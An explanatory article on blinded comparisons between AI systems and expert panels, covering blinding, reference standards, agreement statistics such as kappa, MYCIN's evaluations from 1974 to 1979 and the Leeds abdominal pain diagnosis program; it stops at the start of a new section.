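# Blinded Comparison with Expert Panels as a Test of AI Competence

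## What a blinded comparison with experts is

A blinded comparison with experts tests how well an AI system does professional work. The system and several people work through the same cases, someone removes anything that shows who wrote each answer, and experts who took no part in the work rate the answers. The method entered AI in the 1970s with MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on antibiotics. Researchers now use it to support claims that AI systems match doctors, scientists and other professionals.

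In an invented example, a housing charity collects twenty letters from tenants in dispute with their landlords. Three solicitors and one AI system each write a reply to every letter. These four are the *producers*, and the solicitors form the *human baseline*, the people whose work is compared with the AI's. An assistant deletes names and signatures, puts all eighty replies in the same layout and shuffles them. Five housing lawyers from another city then mark each reply acceptable or unacceptable. These lawyers are the *judges*, and together they form the *panel*. They give 400 verdicts, 100 on each producer's replies. The AI system receives 71 verdicts of "acceptable", and the solicitors receive 76, 70 and 62.

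The system's score of 71 looks ordinary beside the solicitors' scores. Without that human baseline it would look poor, since few people want legal advice that experts reject three times in ten, and a reader could not tell whether the system was weak or the panel was strict.

Replies to the tenants' letters need this kind of comparison because a marker can't check them against a key, as with an arithmetic test. One good solicitor may advise a tenant to negotiate and another to sue, and a legally correct reply can still leave the tenant with no idea what to do next. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in which MYCIN's developers looked back on their own tests, points out that programmers tend to build expert systems for fields where decisions rest heavily on judgment. In such fields, the opinion of other experts is often the best measure available.

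### Why judges do not know whose work they are reading

Judges may hold a machine to a different standard from a colleague. MYCIN's developers suspected this happened in their early studies, where the judges knew a computer had produced the advice. Later experiments tested this directly by changing only the stated source of a piece of work.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 physicians chest X-rays along with diagnostic advice. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but some physicians were told it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label. Physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who have less training in reading X-rays, showed no significant difference. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) did not find this effect again in *Non-task expert physicians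 benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a similar experiment that used only correct advice. The label made no significant difference to either group's quality ratings.

Labelling work as a machine's can also bias judges in the machine's favour. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark and asked them to revise the mark. The experiment involved more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. When the original mark was too harsh, teachers who believed an AI system had set it gave revised marks that were 22% further from the correct one. When the original mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

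Knowing the source may bias judges against the machine, towards it or not at all, depending on the judges and the kind of error. Nobody can subtract this bias afterwards, so the practical remedy is to withhold the label. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) had five physicians rate AI answers with and without knowing the source, and the median was 4 out of 5 both times. This is a loose test of blinding, because the physicians rated different questions in the two stages and had operated the AI systems themselves in the open stage.

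Blinding requires at least deleting names, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also be recognised by their disclaimers, bullet points and long answers. Some studies therefore add *style normalisation*, which means rewriting all the outputs into one format before the judges see them. *AI in the Hot Seat*, which compared seven language models with five physicians on cardiac emergencies, went further than most. A cardiologist removed disclaimers and conversational filler from the models' answers but left the clinical content alone. The researchers then told the 30 judges that they were comparing twelve trainee specialists of varying experience, which gave the judges no reason to look for a machine. The drawback of editing the answers is that judges no longer see exactly what the system wrote, including filler that a real user would have had to read.

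A study can measure whether its blinding worked by running a *blinding check*, in which the judges guess the source of each piece of work. In *Confidence without consensus?*, for instance, eight urologists labelled each of 60 research abstracts "Human", "AI" or "Unsure" and said how confident they were. If the only options are human and AI, and each wrote half of the work, a score of about 50% correct suggests that the blinding worked. Results near that level are common. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones.

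Blinding can also fail outright. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, took 70 questions about medicines that hospital staff had sent to an advice centre, and compared the replies of the centre's physicians with those of ChatGPT 3.5. They cut giveaway phrases from the chatbot's text, but the three judges still identified its replies in 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 cases. Length alone may have been enough to identify them, since the chatbot's replies had a median of 186 words and the physicians' 77. The judges nearly always preferred the physicians' replies. They also found many more factual errors in the chatbot's, so the preference may well have been deserved, but the study cannot rule out that some of it was prejudice.

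Judges can still form beliefs about who produced an answer when a check shows that their guesses are no better than chance. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025), 43 Swedish mental health clinicians rated replies to readers' letters, some written by a newspaper's experts and some by a chatbot. The clinicians guessed the source correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance, yet about 94% preferred the reply they believed was the expert's. The belief may have raised the rating, or a reply that impressed them may have seemed human. Either way, when guesses are at chance level, the effect is spread over both producers and gives neither much of an advantage.

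That reasoning fails when most of the guesses are wrong. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians read pairs of differential diagnoses, which are ranked lists of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. An AI system named CaBot had written one of each pair, and an expert in the *New England Journal of Medicine* had written the other. The physicians identified the source correctly in 16 of 62 trials, or 26%. Random guessing would have got about 31 right, so the low score is not evidence of exceptionally good blinding. The physicians could apparently tell the two kinds of text apart but usually mistook one for the other, and one of them credited CaBot with "Human speech patterns". They also rated CaBot's work higher, and because they usually thought a human had written it, any bias towards human work would have raised its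 ratings.

Many studies don't report whether their judges were blinded. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* reviewed 142 studies in which people rated medical language models. Only 41 stated that the judges were blind to the source, 20 were openly unblinded, and 80 gave no information.

### Two kinds of reference standard

A *reference standard*, often called the gold standard, is the answer that a study treats as correct. It can be what later proved true, such as the result of a biopsy or autopsy, or what experts would say given the same information as the producer.

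Work can meet the standard of expert judgment and still turn out to be wrong, as an example in *The Problem of Evaluation* shows. MYCIN recommends drugs that cover the four bacteria most likely to be making a patient ill, but the laboratory then grows a fifth, a rare one that none of the experts on the case had expected. The laboratory result shows the advice was wrong, even though a good specialist would have advised the same thing that day. Whether the patient recovers doesn't settle the matter either, since some patients die under the best available treatment and others get better on the wrong drug. MYCIN's developers therefore counted the program as correct when it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be mistaken.

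People tend to rate the same decision lower when it turns out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition whose physician decided on a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of the people who have it. Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, though the physician faced the same odds in both cases. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the effect again. This is a reason for researchers who rely on expert opinion to hide the outcome from the judges, as well as the producer's identity.

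If expert opinion is the standard, a study cannot detect a mistake that the whole profession shares, and a system that notices something the experts miss is marked wrong. Judging answers against established facts, such as biopsy results, avoids that problem but restricts the cases a study can use. Doctors take biopsies from patients they already suspect of having a disease, and those patients differ from the people who visit an ordinary clinic.

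### Good enough, or better than someone else

In the housing example, each judge looked at one reply at a time and decided whether it was acceptable. The share of replies judged acceptable is an *acceptability rating*. Many studies use a graded scale, often from 1 to 5, instead of a yes or no. The charity could instead have used a *pairwise comparison*, showing judges two replies to the same letter side by side and asking which was better. The share of comparisons in which judges prefer the AI's reply is its *win rate*.

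A win rate can depend heavily on how ties are counted. Suppose a judge compares the AI system's replies with one solicitor's on all twenty letters, prefers the AI's 11 times and the solicitor's 5 times, and calls the other 4 equal. The AI's win rate is 55% if ties count as losses, 75% if they count as wins, and 69% if they are left out.

A system can have a high win rate and still produce work that is unfit to send, because the better of two bad replies wins. A sound reply can also lose to an excellent one. In their German study of medicines advice, Krichevsky and colleagues had judges both choose between replies and rate each one separately. The judges preferred the physicians' reply in 97% to 100% of cases, which could happen if the chatbot were good but always slightly worse. The ratings rule out that explanation, because all three judges gave the physicians a median of 5 and the chatbot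 a median of 2, which meant "poor" on the study's scale.

### How far the judges agree

If judges disagree about what good work is, their average verdict is weaker evidence about the producers. The simplest measure of how much judges agree is *raw agreement*, how often two judges give the same verdict. Its drawback is that two judges who never read the work would still agree some of the time by chance, just as two tossed coins match about half the time.

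*Kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each judge gives each verdict. For example, two judges might each mark the same 100 answers "correct" or "incorrect" and agree on 86 of them. The table shows two ways this could happen.

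| | Each judge says "correct" 50% of the time | Each judge says "correct" 92% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "correct" | 43 | 85 |
| Both say "incorrect" | 43 | 1 |
| They differ | 14 | 14 |
| Observed agreement | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.853 |
| Kappa | 0.72 | 0.05 |

In the first case, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72. In the second, chance agreement is 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.853, so kappa is 0.007 / 0.147, or about 0.05. Judges who say "correct" almost every time will agree almost every time, whether or not they can recognise a bad answer. Their rejections reveal more about that ability. In the second column, each judge rejected eight answers, only one of which the other also rejected.

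The same thing happens with real data. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) describe two examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether the animals were fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because both passed nearly every dog. When the researchers rearranged the data so that passes and failures were about equally common, with the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. Kappa cannot be calculated if both judges put every item in the same category. This happened in *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, where two judges put all 120 chatbot answers in the same category for diagnosis, so chance agreement was 1 and the formula would have required dividing by zero.

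A low kappa can therefore mean either that the judges really disagree about quality or that the cases contained so few bad answers that the judges had little chance to show whether they could spot one. Reading kappa alongside raw agreement and the share of favourable verdicts helps to distinguish the two. With more than two judges, researchers usually average over every pair, as Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) explain in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*.

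Researchers often measure agreement on numerical scores with the *intraclass correlation*, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the pieces of work rather than between the judges. One version measures the reliability of a single judge's scores, and another, easily confused with it, measures the reliability of the panel's average. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five judges scored chatbot answers about kidney disease, and the intraclass correlation for accuracy was 0.647 for a single judge and 0.902 for the average of all five. The second figure is higher because averaging cancels out much of the individual judges' noise, but any two judges may still differ a good deal.

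### Five choices to watch

The *panel* is the group of judges, and it matters who they are and whether they have a stake in the result. Krichevsky and colleagues' three judges were also co-authors of the paper. *Blinding* covers what the researchers hid and whether they checked that it stayed hidden. The *case sample* is the set of problems and how they were chosen. The same German team took 70 consecutive queries, so it could not pick flattering ones. The *reference standard* defines what counts as correct. The *handling of disagreement* is the last part. A study may average the judges' scores, take a majority vote or have the judges talk until they agree. With few cases or a divided panel, a study can miss a real difference between producers. Researchers often leave this part out. Of the 24 studies of AI-written diabetes leaflets and similar material in *Assessing the information quality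 of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes*, ten reported a statistic for how far the judges agreed.

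## MYCIN and the meningitis specialists, 1974 to 1979

A doctor who suspects a serious infection often has to choose drugs before anyone knows which organism is causing it. A blood sample may show bacterial growth within 12 hours, but identifying the bacterium takes 24 to 48 hours or longer, as Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975) explain in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*. The doctor may also know little about infections, as when a heart patient falls ill after surgery. MYCIN's developers wanted the program to act as the specialist such a doctor would consult. They also hoped to reduce overprescribing. One in four Americans had received penicillin in a recent year, and almost 90% of those prescriptions were unnecessary.

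MYCIN asked questions on a computer terminal and the doctor typed the answers. In the sample consultation that Davis and colleagues print, the patient is a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. The doctor reports that the organism is a gram-negative rod, a broad class of bacteria, and that it probably entered through the gut. MYCIN lists six organisms that could be responsible and recommends two drugs, gentamicin and clindamycin, which together cover all six. When the doctor rules out clindamycin, the program recommends gentamicin and chloramphenicol instead.

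MYCIN's advice came from rules that specialists had helped to write, about 200 of them in 1975 and eventually 450. Under one rule, the program could conclude with a strength of 0.7 out of 1 that the organism was *Bacteroides* if the patient had a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably entered through the gut. MYCIN worked backwards from the conclusions it might reach to the facts that would support them, asked the doctor for those facts, and added up the evidence for and against each organism. When two members of the team later varied the rules' strengths over a wide range, the program's advice in the meningitis study described below hardly changed.

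### Two studies in which the judges knew

By 1973 the team had run perhaps a hundred cases through MYCIN, and its own infectious disease doctors were increasingly impressed. They knew that outsiders would not take their word for it, so in 1974 Edward Shortliffe, who was writing his doctoral dissertation on the program, formally tested it on 15 cases of bacteremia, or bacteria in the blood. The judges were five faculty members and fellows from Stanford's infectious disease division. Each ran one case through the program to see how it worked, then read printouts of MYCIN's questions and advice for the other 14. They gave MYCIN an approval rating of just under 75%.

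That rating seemed low for a program that was supposed to be an expert, but *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that the team had no idea what rating a human expert would get. The judges also said they couldn't get a feel for a patient by reading a list of computer questions, and wondered how the program could. Some of them balked at the hours of work. Critics pointed out that all five judges worked where the program had been built, although prescribing habits and bacterial resistance vary by region. Some evidence suggested that the judges were stricter with a computer than they would have been with a colleague.

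The team began a second bacteremia study in January 1976 and changed several of these things. Five of the ten judges were now nationally recognised specialists from other centres, and the other five were Stanford fellows. The judges received the clinical details directly and no longer had to reconstruct each case from MYCIN's questions. They also received a small fee to encourage them to spend the time. The 15 patients came from a consecutive series with positive blood cultures, with a few stated exclusions. Each judge wrote down a diagnosis and a treatment before seeing MYCIN's.

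The fee did little good, and some judges took more than 12 months to return their booklets. All ten still knew they were judging a computer. One of them doubted that it had "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is" and added that you would have to see such a patient to judge. That objection applies to anyone, human or not, who gives advice from written notes. But the judges saw no advice from human specialists working from the same notes, so the study could not show whether they would have raised it against a colleague.

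Overall approval was about 75% again, which discouraged the team because they had improved the program considerably since 1974. They began to wonder whether specialists disagreed so much that 75% was close to the highest score anyone could get.

### Why the same study reports 75% and 90.9%

The published paper on the 1976 study also gives MYCIN a score of 90.9%. The two figures come from the same verdicts on the same treatments, counted in different ways. The calculation appears in a grant proposal from about 1977 by the project's principal investigator, the pharmacologist Stanley Cohen, written when nine of the ten judges had replied.

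Eleven of the 15 patients had a real infection, and in the other four the bacteria were probably contaminants. Nine judges each assessed MYCIN's choice of drugs for the 11 infected patients, giving 99 verdicts. In 75% of them, the judge had either chosen the same drugs or found MYCIN's an acceptable alternative. The higher figure, 90.9%, is the share of patients (10 of 11) for whom a majority of the judges accepted the treatment.

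Majority voting raises the score because it discards the minority's votes. If nine judges each independently approved 75% of treatments, a majority would approve about 95% of them. So 10 out of 11 is roughly what one would expect if individual judges approved 75% of the program's treatments, and it adds nothing to the case for MYCIN.

The developers later seem to have confused the two measures. *The Problem of Evaluation* states that in the first two studies a *majority* of experts approved MYCIN's performance in about 75% of cases, and that the team wanted majority approval in at least 90% of cases before any clinical use. According to Cohen's figures, MYCIN's drug choices in the 1976 study had already reached that target.

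The proposal also reports that MYCIN chose exactly the same drugs as a given judge 12% of the time, while any two judges chose the same drugs as each other 35% of the time. Exact agreement is a strict measure, and MYCIN could still have been giving good advice, since many infections have several reasonable treatments. Finding out required asking the specialists to judge each other's choices. Cohen wrote that the ideal question was whether experts rated MYCIN correct at least as often as they rated each other correct, but the 1976 forms had not collected the answers.

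### Ten prescriptions for every patient

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) showed the judges both human prescriptions and MYCIN's without revealing which were which. They also switched to a different disease, meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to treat it on clinical signs alone, before the organism is identified.

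A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked or what its meningitis rules contained picked ten patients from the past records of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. The cases had to be difficult and varied, with one to three viral cases and at least one bacterial, one fungal and one tuberculous case. In six of the ten, no organism was visible under the microscope in the patient's spinal fluid. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the developers' book on MYCIN, wrongly calls these cases "randomly selected". Yu and colleagues argue that random or consecutive cases might have been too much alike to test either the program or the doctors properly. The scores therefore measure performance on hard cases, not on a normal month's admissions.

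The physician's summary of each case covered the history, examination, laboratory results and hospital course up to the point of treatment. MYCIN received only what was in the summaries, and the team did not change the program. The same summaries went to eight people at Stanford: five faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a senior postdoctoral fellow in the same field, a senior resident (a doctor still in specialist training) and a senior medical student. The resident and the student had just finished six weeks in infectious diseases. All eight could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. The treatment the county hospital had actually given was the tenth set of prescriptions.

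Yu and colleagues say that none of the eight was associated with MYCIN. But in their acknowledgements they thank 13 specialists for taking part, without saying who did what. One of them is Thomas Merigan, who co-wrote the first MYCIN paper in 1973. If he was one of the five faculty producers, one member of the human baseline had some connection with the program.

The eight judges all worked outside Stanford and had published on the treatment of meningitis. For each patient, they received the summary and the ten prescriptions in random order and a standard format. They first wrote down their own choice of treatment, then marked each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Across the ten patients, the judges gave 800 verdicts.

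Nobody told the judges that one of the prescribers was a computer. Yu and colleagues do not report checking whether the blinding worked, but MYCIN's answers offered far fewer clues to their source than a chatbot's do, because a prescription in a standard format is a few drug names and doses, with no prose style to recognise. The developers compared their method to the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging written messages, although the meningitis judges were not trying to spot a machine.

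Because the team asked for fewer opinions and used a simpler checklist, it finished collecting them in less than half the time the 1976 study took.

### What the judges accepted

The table gives the results for all ten producers. "Acceptable" includes prescriptions that a judge marked as equivalent to their own.

| Producer | Acceptable verdicts, out of 80 | Patients for whom at least five of eight judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Patients whose treatable pathogen the drugs failed to cover, out of 10 |
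|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's 65% was the best score in the study, though it was lower than the 75% that had disappointed its developers. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that faculty members received "at best a 70-80% rating", but the best faculty rating in the published table is 62.5%, or five patients in ten if majorities are counted. The table is the better source because it gives the counts behind each percentage.

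MYCIN beat the top-rated faculty member by two verdicts out of 80, a difference far too small to show that either was better. The statistical test that Yu and colleagues report rejects the hypothesis that all ten producers were equally good (p < 0.01), but a gap between the student and everyone else could produce that result even if MYCIN and the specialists were equally good. The test also appears to treat the eight judges as the only source of chance variation, so it doesn't account for chance in which ten patients the physician picked. It is safe to conclude only that the panel accepted MYCIN's treatments about as often as those of good specialists.

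If the study had included only MYCIN and the five faculty members, similar scores could have meant either that MYCIN was as good as they were or that the judges couldn't tell good treatment from bad. The junior participants' scores help to separate these explanations. The resident got 45%, and the student's 30% was less than half of MYCIN's score, so the panel could recognise weaker work. The ordering isn't perfect, as the fellow outscored three of the five faculty members and the resident outscored one, and a single student is a small sample. Still, including people who ought to do worse is an easy way to check that a panel's ratings reflect skill.

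In all three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone. The first patient had meningococcal meningitis. Four judges had also chosen penicillin, but the other four wanted to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory identified the organism. Those four rejected MYCIN's prescription, and a four-four split did not count as a majority. In the second case the organism was group B *Streptococcus*, for which most judges had chosen ampicillin and gentamicin. In the third it was *Listeria*, for which most judges had chosen a two-drug combination.

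The last column of the table shows that MYCIN's drugs covered the organism in each of these patients. A study that used the laboratory result as its reference standard would have marked all three prescriptions correct. The judges wanted broader coverage because they had to consider what else the patient might have had. Neither MYCIN's prescriptions nor the judges' objections were clearly mistaken, since a risky choice can still turn out well.

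### One patient with tuberculosis

The laboratory result is also an imperfect standard, because a doctor can meet it by giving every patient several broad-spectrum drugs. The county hospital's doctors did something similar. Their treatment never missed a pathogen, but they prescribed two or three drugs in eight cases, and one drug or none would have been enough in six of them. Unnecessary drugs expose patients to side effects and to further infections with resistant organisms. MYCIN and the three faculty members who missed no pathogen prescribed more selectively.

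The two standards also rank the faculty differently. The highest-rated faculty member missed a pathogen, and the lowest-rated missed none.

Yu and colleagues emphasise that MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable organism. The table lists seven such failures by other producers, five of them with the same patient, who had tuberculous meningitis. Each producer treated each patient once, so all five producers with any failures must have failed on this one. The student was responsible for the other two failures, giving no drug to a patient with meningococcal meningitis and too little of a single drug to one with a fungal infection. If the physician had chosen a different tuberculosis case, everyone except the student might have had a perfect record.

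That makes the column weak evidence of a general difference between MYCIN and the specialists, though it shows well how a program can help. The patient had had a headache and other neurological symptoms for a week before admission, which is a subtle sign of tuberculosis. Half the prescribers missed the diagnosis or did not treat for it. MYCIN checked the risk factors for each kind of meningitis every time, including rare ones, once someone had written the rules for them.

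### How far the eight judges agreed

The journal's editors had made the team shorten its analysis, and some questions about the panel remained. In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, re-examined the 800 verdicts and wrote an internal memo, which *The Problem of Evaluation* summarises.

He first looked for verdicts that contradicted each other. In 15 instances, a judge rejected a prescription identical to the one the judge had just written. In another 22, a judge gave different marks to identical treatments for the same patient. These 37 verdicts made up 4.6% of the total, while MYCIN led the best faculty member by two verdicts. The likely cause was the form. It listed doses as well as drugs because the team wanted opinions on both, and judges who were supposed to rate only the choice of drugs sometimes marked a prescription down for its dose. A similar problem had occurred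 in 1976, when the team asked judges to pick drugs for the organisms on MYCIN's list. The judges kept treating the organisms they suspected themselves, and the team had to discard the answers.

Letsinger then counted how many of the 100 prescriptions had at least six of the eight judges agreeing on whether they were acceptable. For 53 prescriptions, fewer than six agreed. If each judge had chosen at random, answering "acceptable" 53.5% of the time (the panel's overall rate), that number would have been about 70. The judges therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin.

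On average, two judges gave the same verdict 59.1% of the time. *The Problem of Evaluation* does not convert this into a kappa, the measure that corrects for chance agreement, but the published table allows an estimate. The judges accepted 428 prescriptions out of 800, or 53.5%. If every judge accepted that share, two of them would agree by chance in 0.535² + 0.465² = 0.502 of cases, and

kappa = (0.591 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.18

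The result would be slightly higher if some judges were more lenient than others. The dog eye examiners in the previous section had the same kappa because they passed nearly every animal. The meningitis judges accepted only about half the prescriptions, so their low kappa reflects real disagreement about what was acceptable.

Letsinger looked for a pattern in the judges' disagreement that he could correct for. Pairs of judges with similar acceptance rates agreed no more often than other pairs (the rank correlation was 0.04), so he could not resolve the disagreement by adjusting scores for leniency. The disagreement also did not come from one or two confusing patients or eccentric producers. He then considered whether the judges belonged to different schools of thought. Judges 1, 3 and 4 agreed with each other more than average, as did judges 2 and 6, and the two groups tended to disagree.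 But judge 8 agreed with all five more than average, and the clusters were too slight to explain much.

The difficulty of the cases probably explains some of the disagreement among the judges. Yu and colleagues expected that more routine patients would have produced more consensus. The method of counting may also have inflated the disagreement, because the ten prescriptions for each patient contained an average of only 4.2 different treatments. If two judges differed over a treatment that appeared in four prescriptions, that counted as four disagreements instead of one.

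Disagreement among judges tends to push scores toward the average. In the extreme case, where judges agree only half the time, each prescriber gets about 40 acceptable verdicts out of 80, whatever the quality of the work. The disagreement in the meningitis study therefore narrowed the gaps between scores, which may explain some of the similarity between MYCIN and the faculty. The student's low score is stronger evidence of a real difference than it looks, because it stood out despite this effect.

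Letsinger also found a way to answer Cohen's question, by scoring the judges as if they had been producers. The judges had all written down their own treatments, and 71 of the 80 matched a producer's prescription, so for these he could use the other seven judges' ratings of that prescription. The judges averaged 69.9%. The chapter compares this with a mean of 58.5% for the producers, but the published table gives 53.5%. Four of the eight judges scored higher than MYCIN, and the other four scored between MYCIN and the eighth-ranked producer. The judges' scores may also be where the "70-80%" came from.

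The outside specialists appeared to do better than both MYCIN and their counterparts at Stanford. But they had the advantage of being able to look at the ten prescriptions before writing their own. The form asked each judge to write down a treatment on the first page before turning to the list, though nothing enforced this order. A judge who looked at the list first might have been reminded of tuberculosis, for example, whereas the Stanford producers worked alone. The developers suspected that this accounted for part of the gap, since three of the five faculty members had the publications to qualify as judges. A later study could avoid the problem by collecting the judges' own answers before sending them anyone else's.

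### From a good score to the hospital ward

*The Problem of Evaluation* sets out nine steps between the idea for an expert system and its general release:

1. Design the system and state its long-term goals.
2. Build a prototype to show that the idea is feasible.
3. Refine it on informal test cases.
4. Formally evaluate the quality of its decisions.
5. Formally evaluate whether its intended users accept it.
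6. Run it for a long period in a trial setting.
7. Study whether it is useful on a large scale.
8. Change the program so that it can be widely distributed.
9. Release it, with firm plans for maintenance and updates.

The three MYCIN studies belong to step 4. Few programs had reached that step then, and the chapter names only PROSPECTOR, which advised on mineral exploration, as another main example. Many systems never got past step 3, and almost none had been formally tested at step 5. Following the steps in order helps developers work out why doctors reject a program. If it has already passed step 4, they have reason to trust its advice and can look for the cause in the typing it requires, its wording or the time it takes.

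The MYCIN team had intended from the beginning to test the program on hospital wards, but *Major Lessons from This Work* records that "this experiment was never undertaken". The developers retired the infectious disease rules in 1978. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* published the meningitis results, in which MYCIN scored 65%, as *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* on 21 September 1979. By then MYCIN was no longer under development as a medical tool.

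MYCIN was impractical for reasons that had little to do with the quality of its advice. A consultation usually involved 50 or 60 questions, and few doctors wanted to type that many answers when they could phone a specialist. Some of the answers were already stored on other computers in the same building. Doctors could not begin with the facts they thought important, and had to wait for MYCIN to prompt for them. The program also needed an expensive computer and covered only a narrow range of infections. None of this affected the meningitis study, because a physician prepared the case summaries in advance and the judges never used the program.

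In 1976, after reading all 15 cases, the nine judges who had replied rated MYCIN's usefulness at the time as a clinical tool. One said "considerable", six said "some" and two said "none", although as a group they had accepted 75% of its treatments.

The project also lost its medical funding after three years, and the agencies that continued to pay were interested in the computer science. Its doctors were moving on by 1977. Those who remained at Stanford worked in a teaching hospital, where colleagues had less need of such advice or did not want it, so the team was designing for community doctors it rarely met. The developers later called it naive to have believed that a proven need and a high-performing program would be enough. For ONCOCIN, a later system for cancer treatment, they chose a task in which doctors already filled in a standard chart, so that the program could take its information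 from that chart.

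## Diagnosis programs tested on cases with a known answer, 1972 to 1994

MYCIN's developers relied on expert opinion to judge its choice of drugs. With a diagnosis, an operation or an autopsy often reveals what is wrong with the patient, so researchers can wait for that result and score every diagnosis against it.

### Abdominal pain in Leeds

A patient who arrives at hospital with sudden abdominal pain may need surgery within hours or no treatment at all. In 1971 the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues at the General Infirmary in Leeds tested a program that gave the probability of each of seven diagnoses, including "non-specific abdominal pain", the label for pain with no apparent cause. Hasman notes in a commentary on the study that the team chose this problem because such patients are common, a short list of conditions covers nearly all of them, and the surgeon usually finds out the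 correct diagnosis.

The program used Bayes' theorem. For each disease, it took the share of patients who have that disease and multiplied it by how often each of the patient's symptoms occurs in people with it:

P(disease | symptoms) ∝ P(disease) × P(symptom 1 | disease) × P(symptom 2 | disease) × …

Dividing each product by the total for all the diseases turns the products into probabilities. In an invented example with only two conditions, 40% of patients have appendicitis and 60% have non-specific pain. Pain that moves to the lower right occurs in 70% of the first group and 20% of the second, and tense abdominal muscles occur in 60% and 20%. A patient with both symptoms scores 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.168 for appendicitis and 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024 for non-specific pain, so the probability of appendicitis is 0.168 / (0.168 + 0.024), or 87.5%. The method assumes that the symptoms are independent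 within each disease. If two of them usually occur together, it counts the same evidence twice.

Over eleven months, the team studied 304 emergency patients admitted to one surgical unit. They included every patient whose pain had begun in the week before admission, who could give a history, and whose doctors eventually reached a diagnosis. A registrar, a surgeon in the middle of specialist training, examined each patient, and the team entered the registrar's findings into the program. They also recorded the diagnoses made by the registrar and by the most senior doctor on the case.

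The program gave the highest probability to the correct diagnosis in 279 patients (91.8%). The senior doctors were right in 242 (79.6%), and the registrars, whose findings the program used, were right in 77.0%. The comparison was somewhat biased against the program, because senior doctors often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The team also counted as failures ten patients whom the program had no real chance of diagnosing correctly: eight had conditions not on its list, and the doctors of the other two couldn't agree on which findings to enter. Without those ten, the program's score was 94.9%.

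Most of the program's advantage came from telling appendicitis apart from non-specific pain. Patients with those two conditions made up 28 of the 37 extra cases it got right. The senior doctors diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients who had only non-specific pain, while the program made that mistake in 6. Caution might explain the doctors' mistakes here, since a needless operation is usually less dangerous than a burst appendix. But it can't explain why they also mistook six real cases of appendicitis for non-specific pain and watched those patients for more than eight hours before deciding to operate. The team estimated that following the program would have delayed none of the appendicitis operations and caused six unnecessary ones, compared with the more than twenty that the surgeons performed.

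The team withheld the program's diagnosis from the clinicians in case it changed how they treated the patient. The findings were entered into the program before anyone knew the outcome, so nobody could adjust them to fit it. The study needed no blinded judges because nobody had to rate the quality of an answer.

The known answers were not all certain, though. Non-specific pain was the final diagnosis for 149 patients (49%). Some of them had an operation that found nothing, but others got better and went home without surgery, so the group could have included mild cases of appendicitis that settled by themselves. The clinical team also seems to have made the final diagnoses itself, which would tend to favour the doctors' original opinions over the program's.

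### The Leeds program in other hospitals

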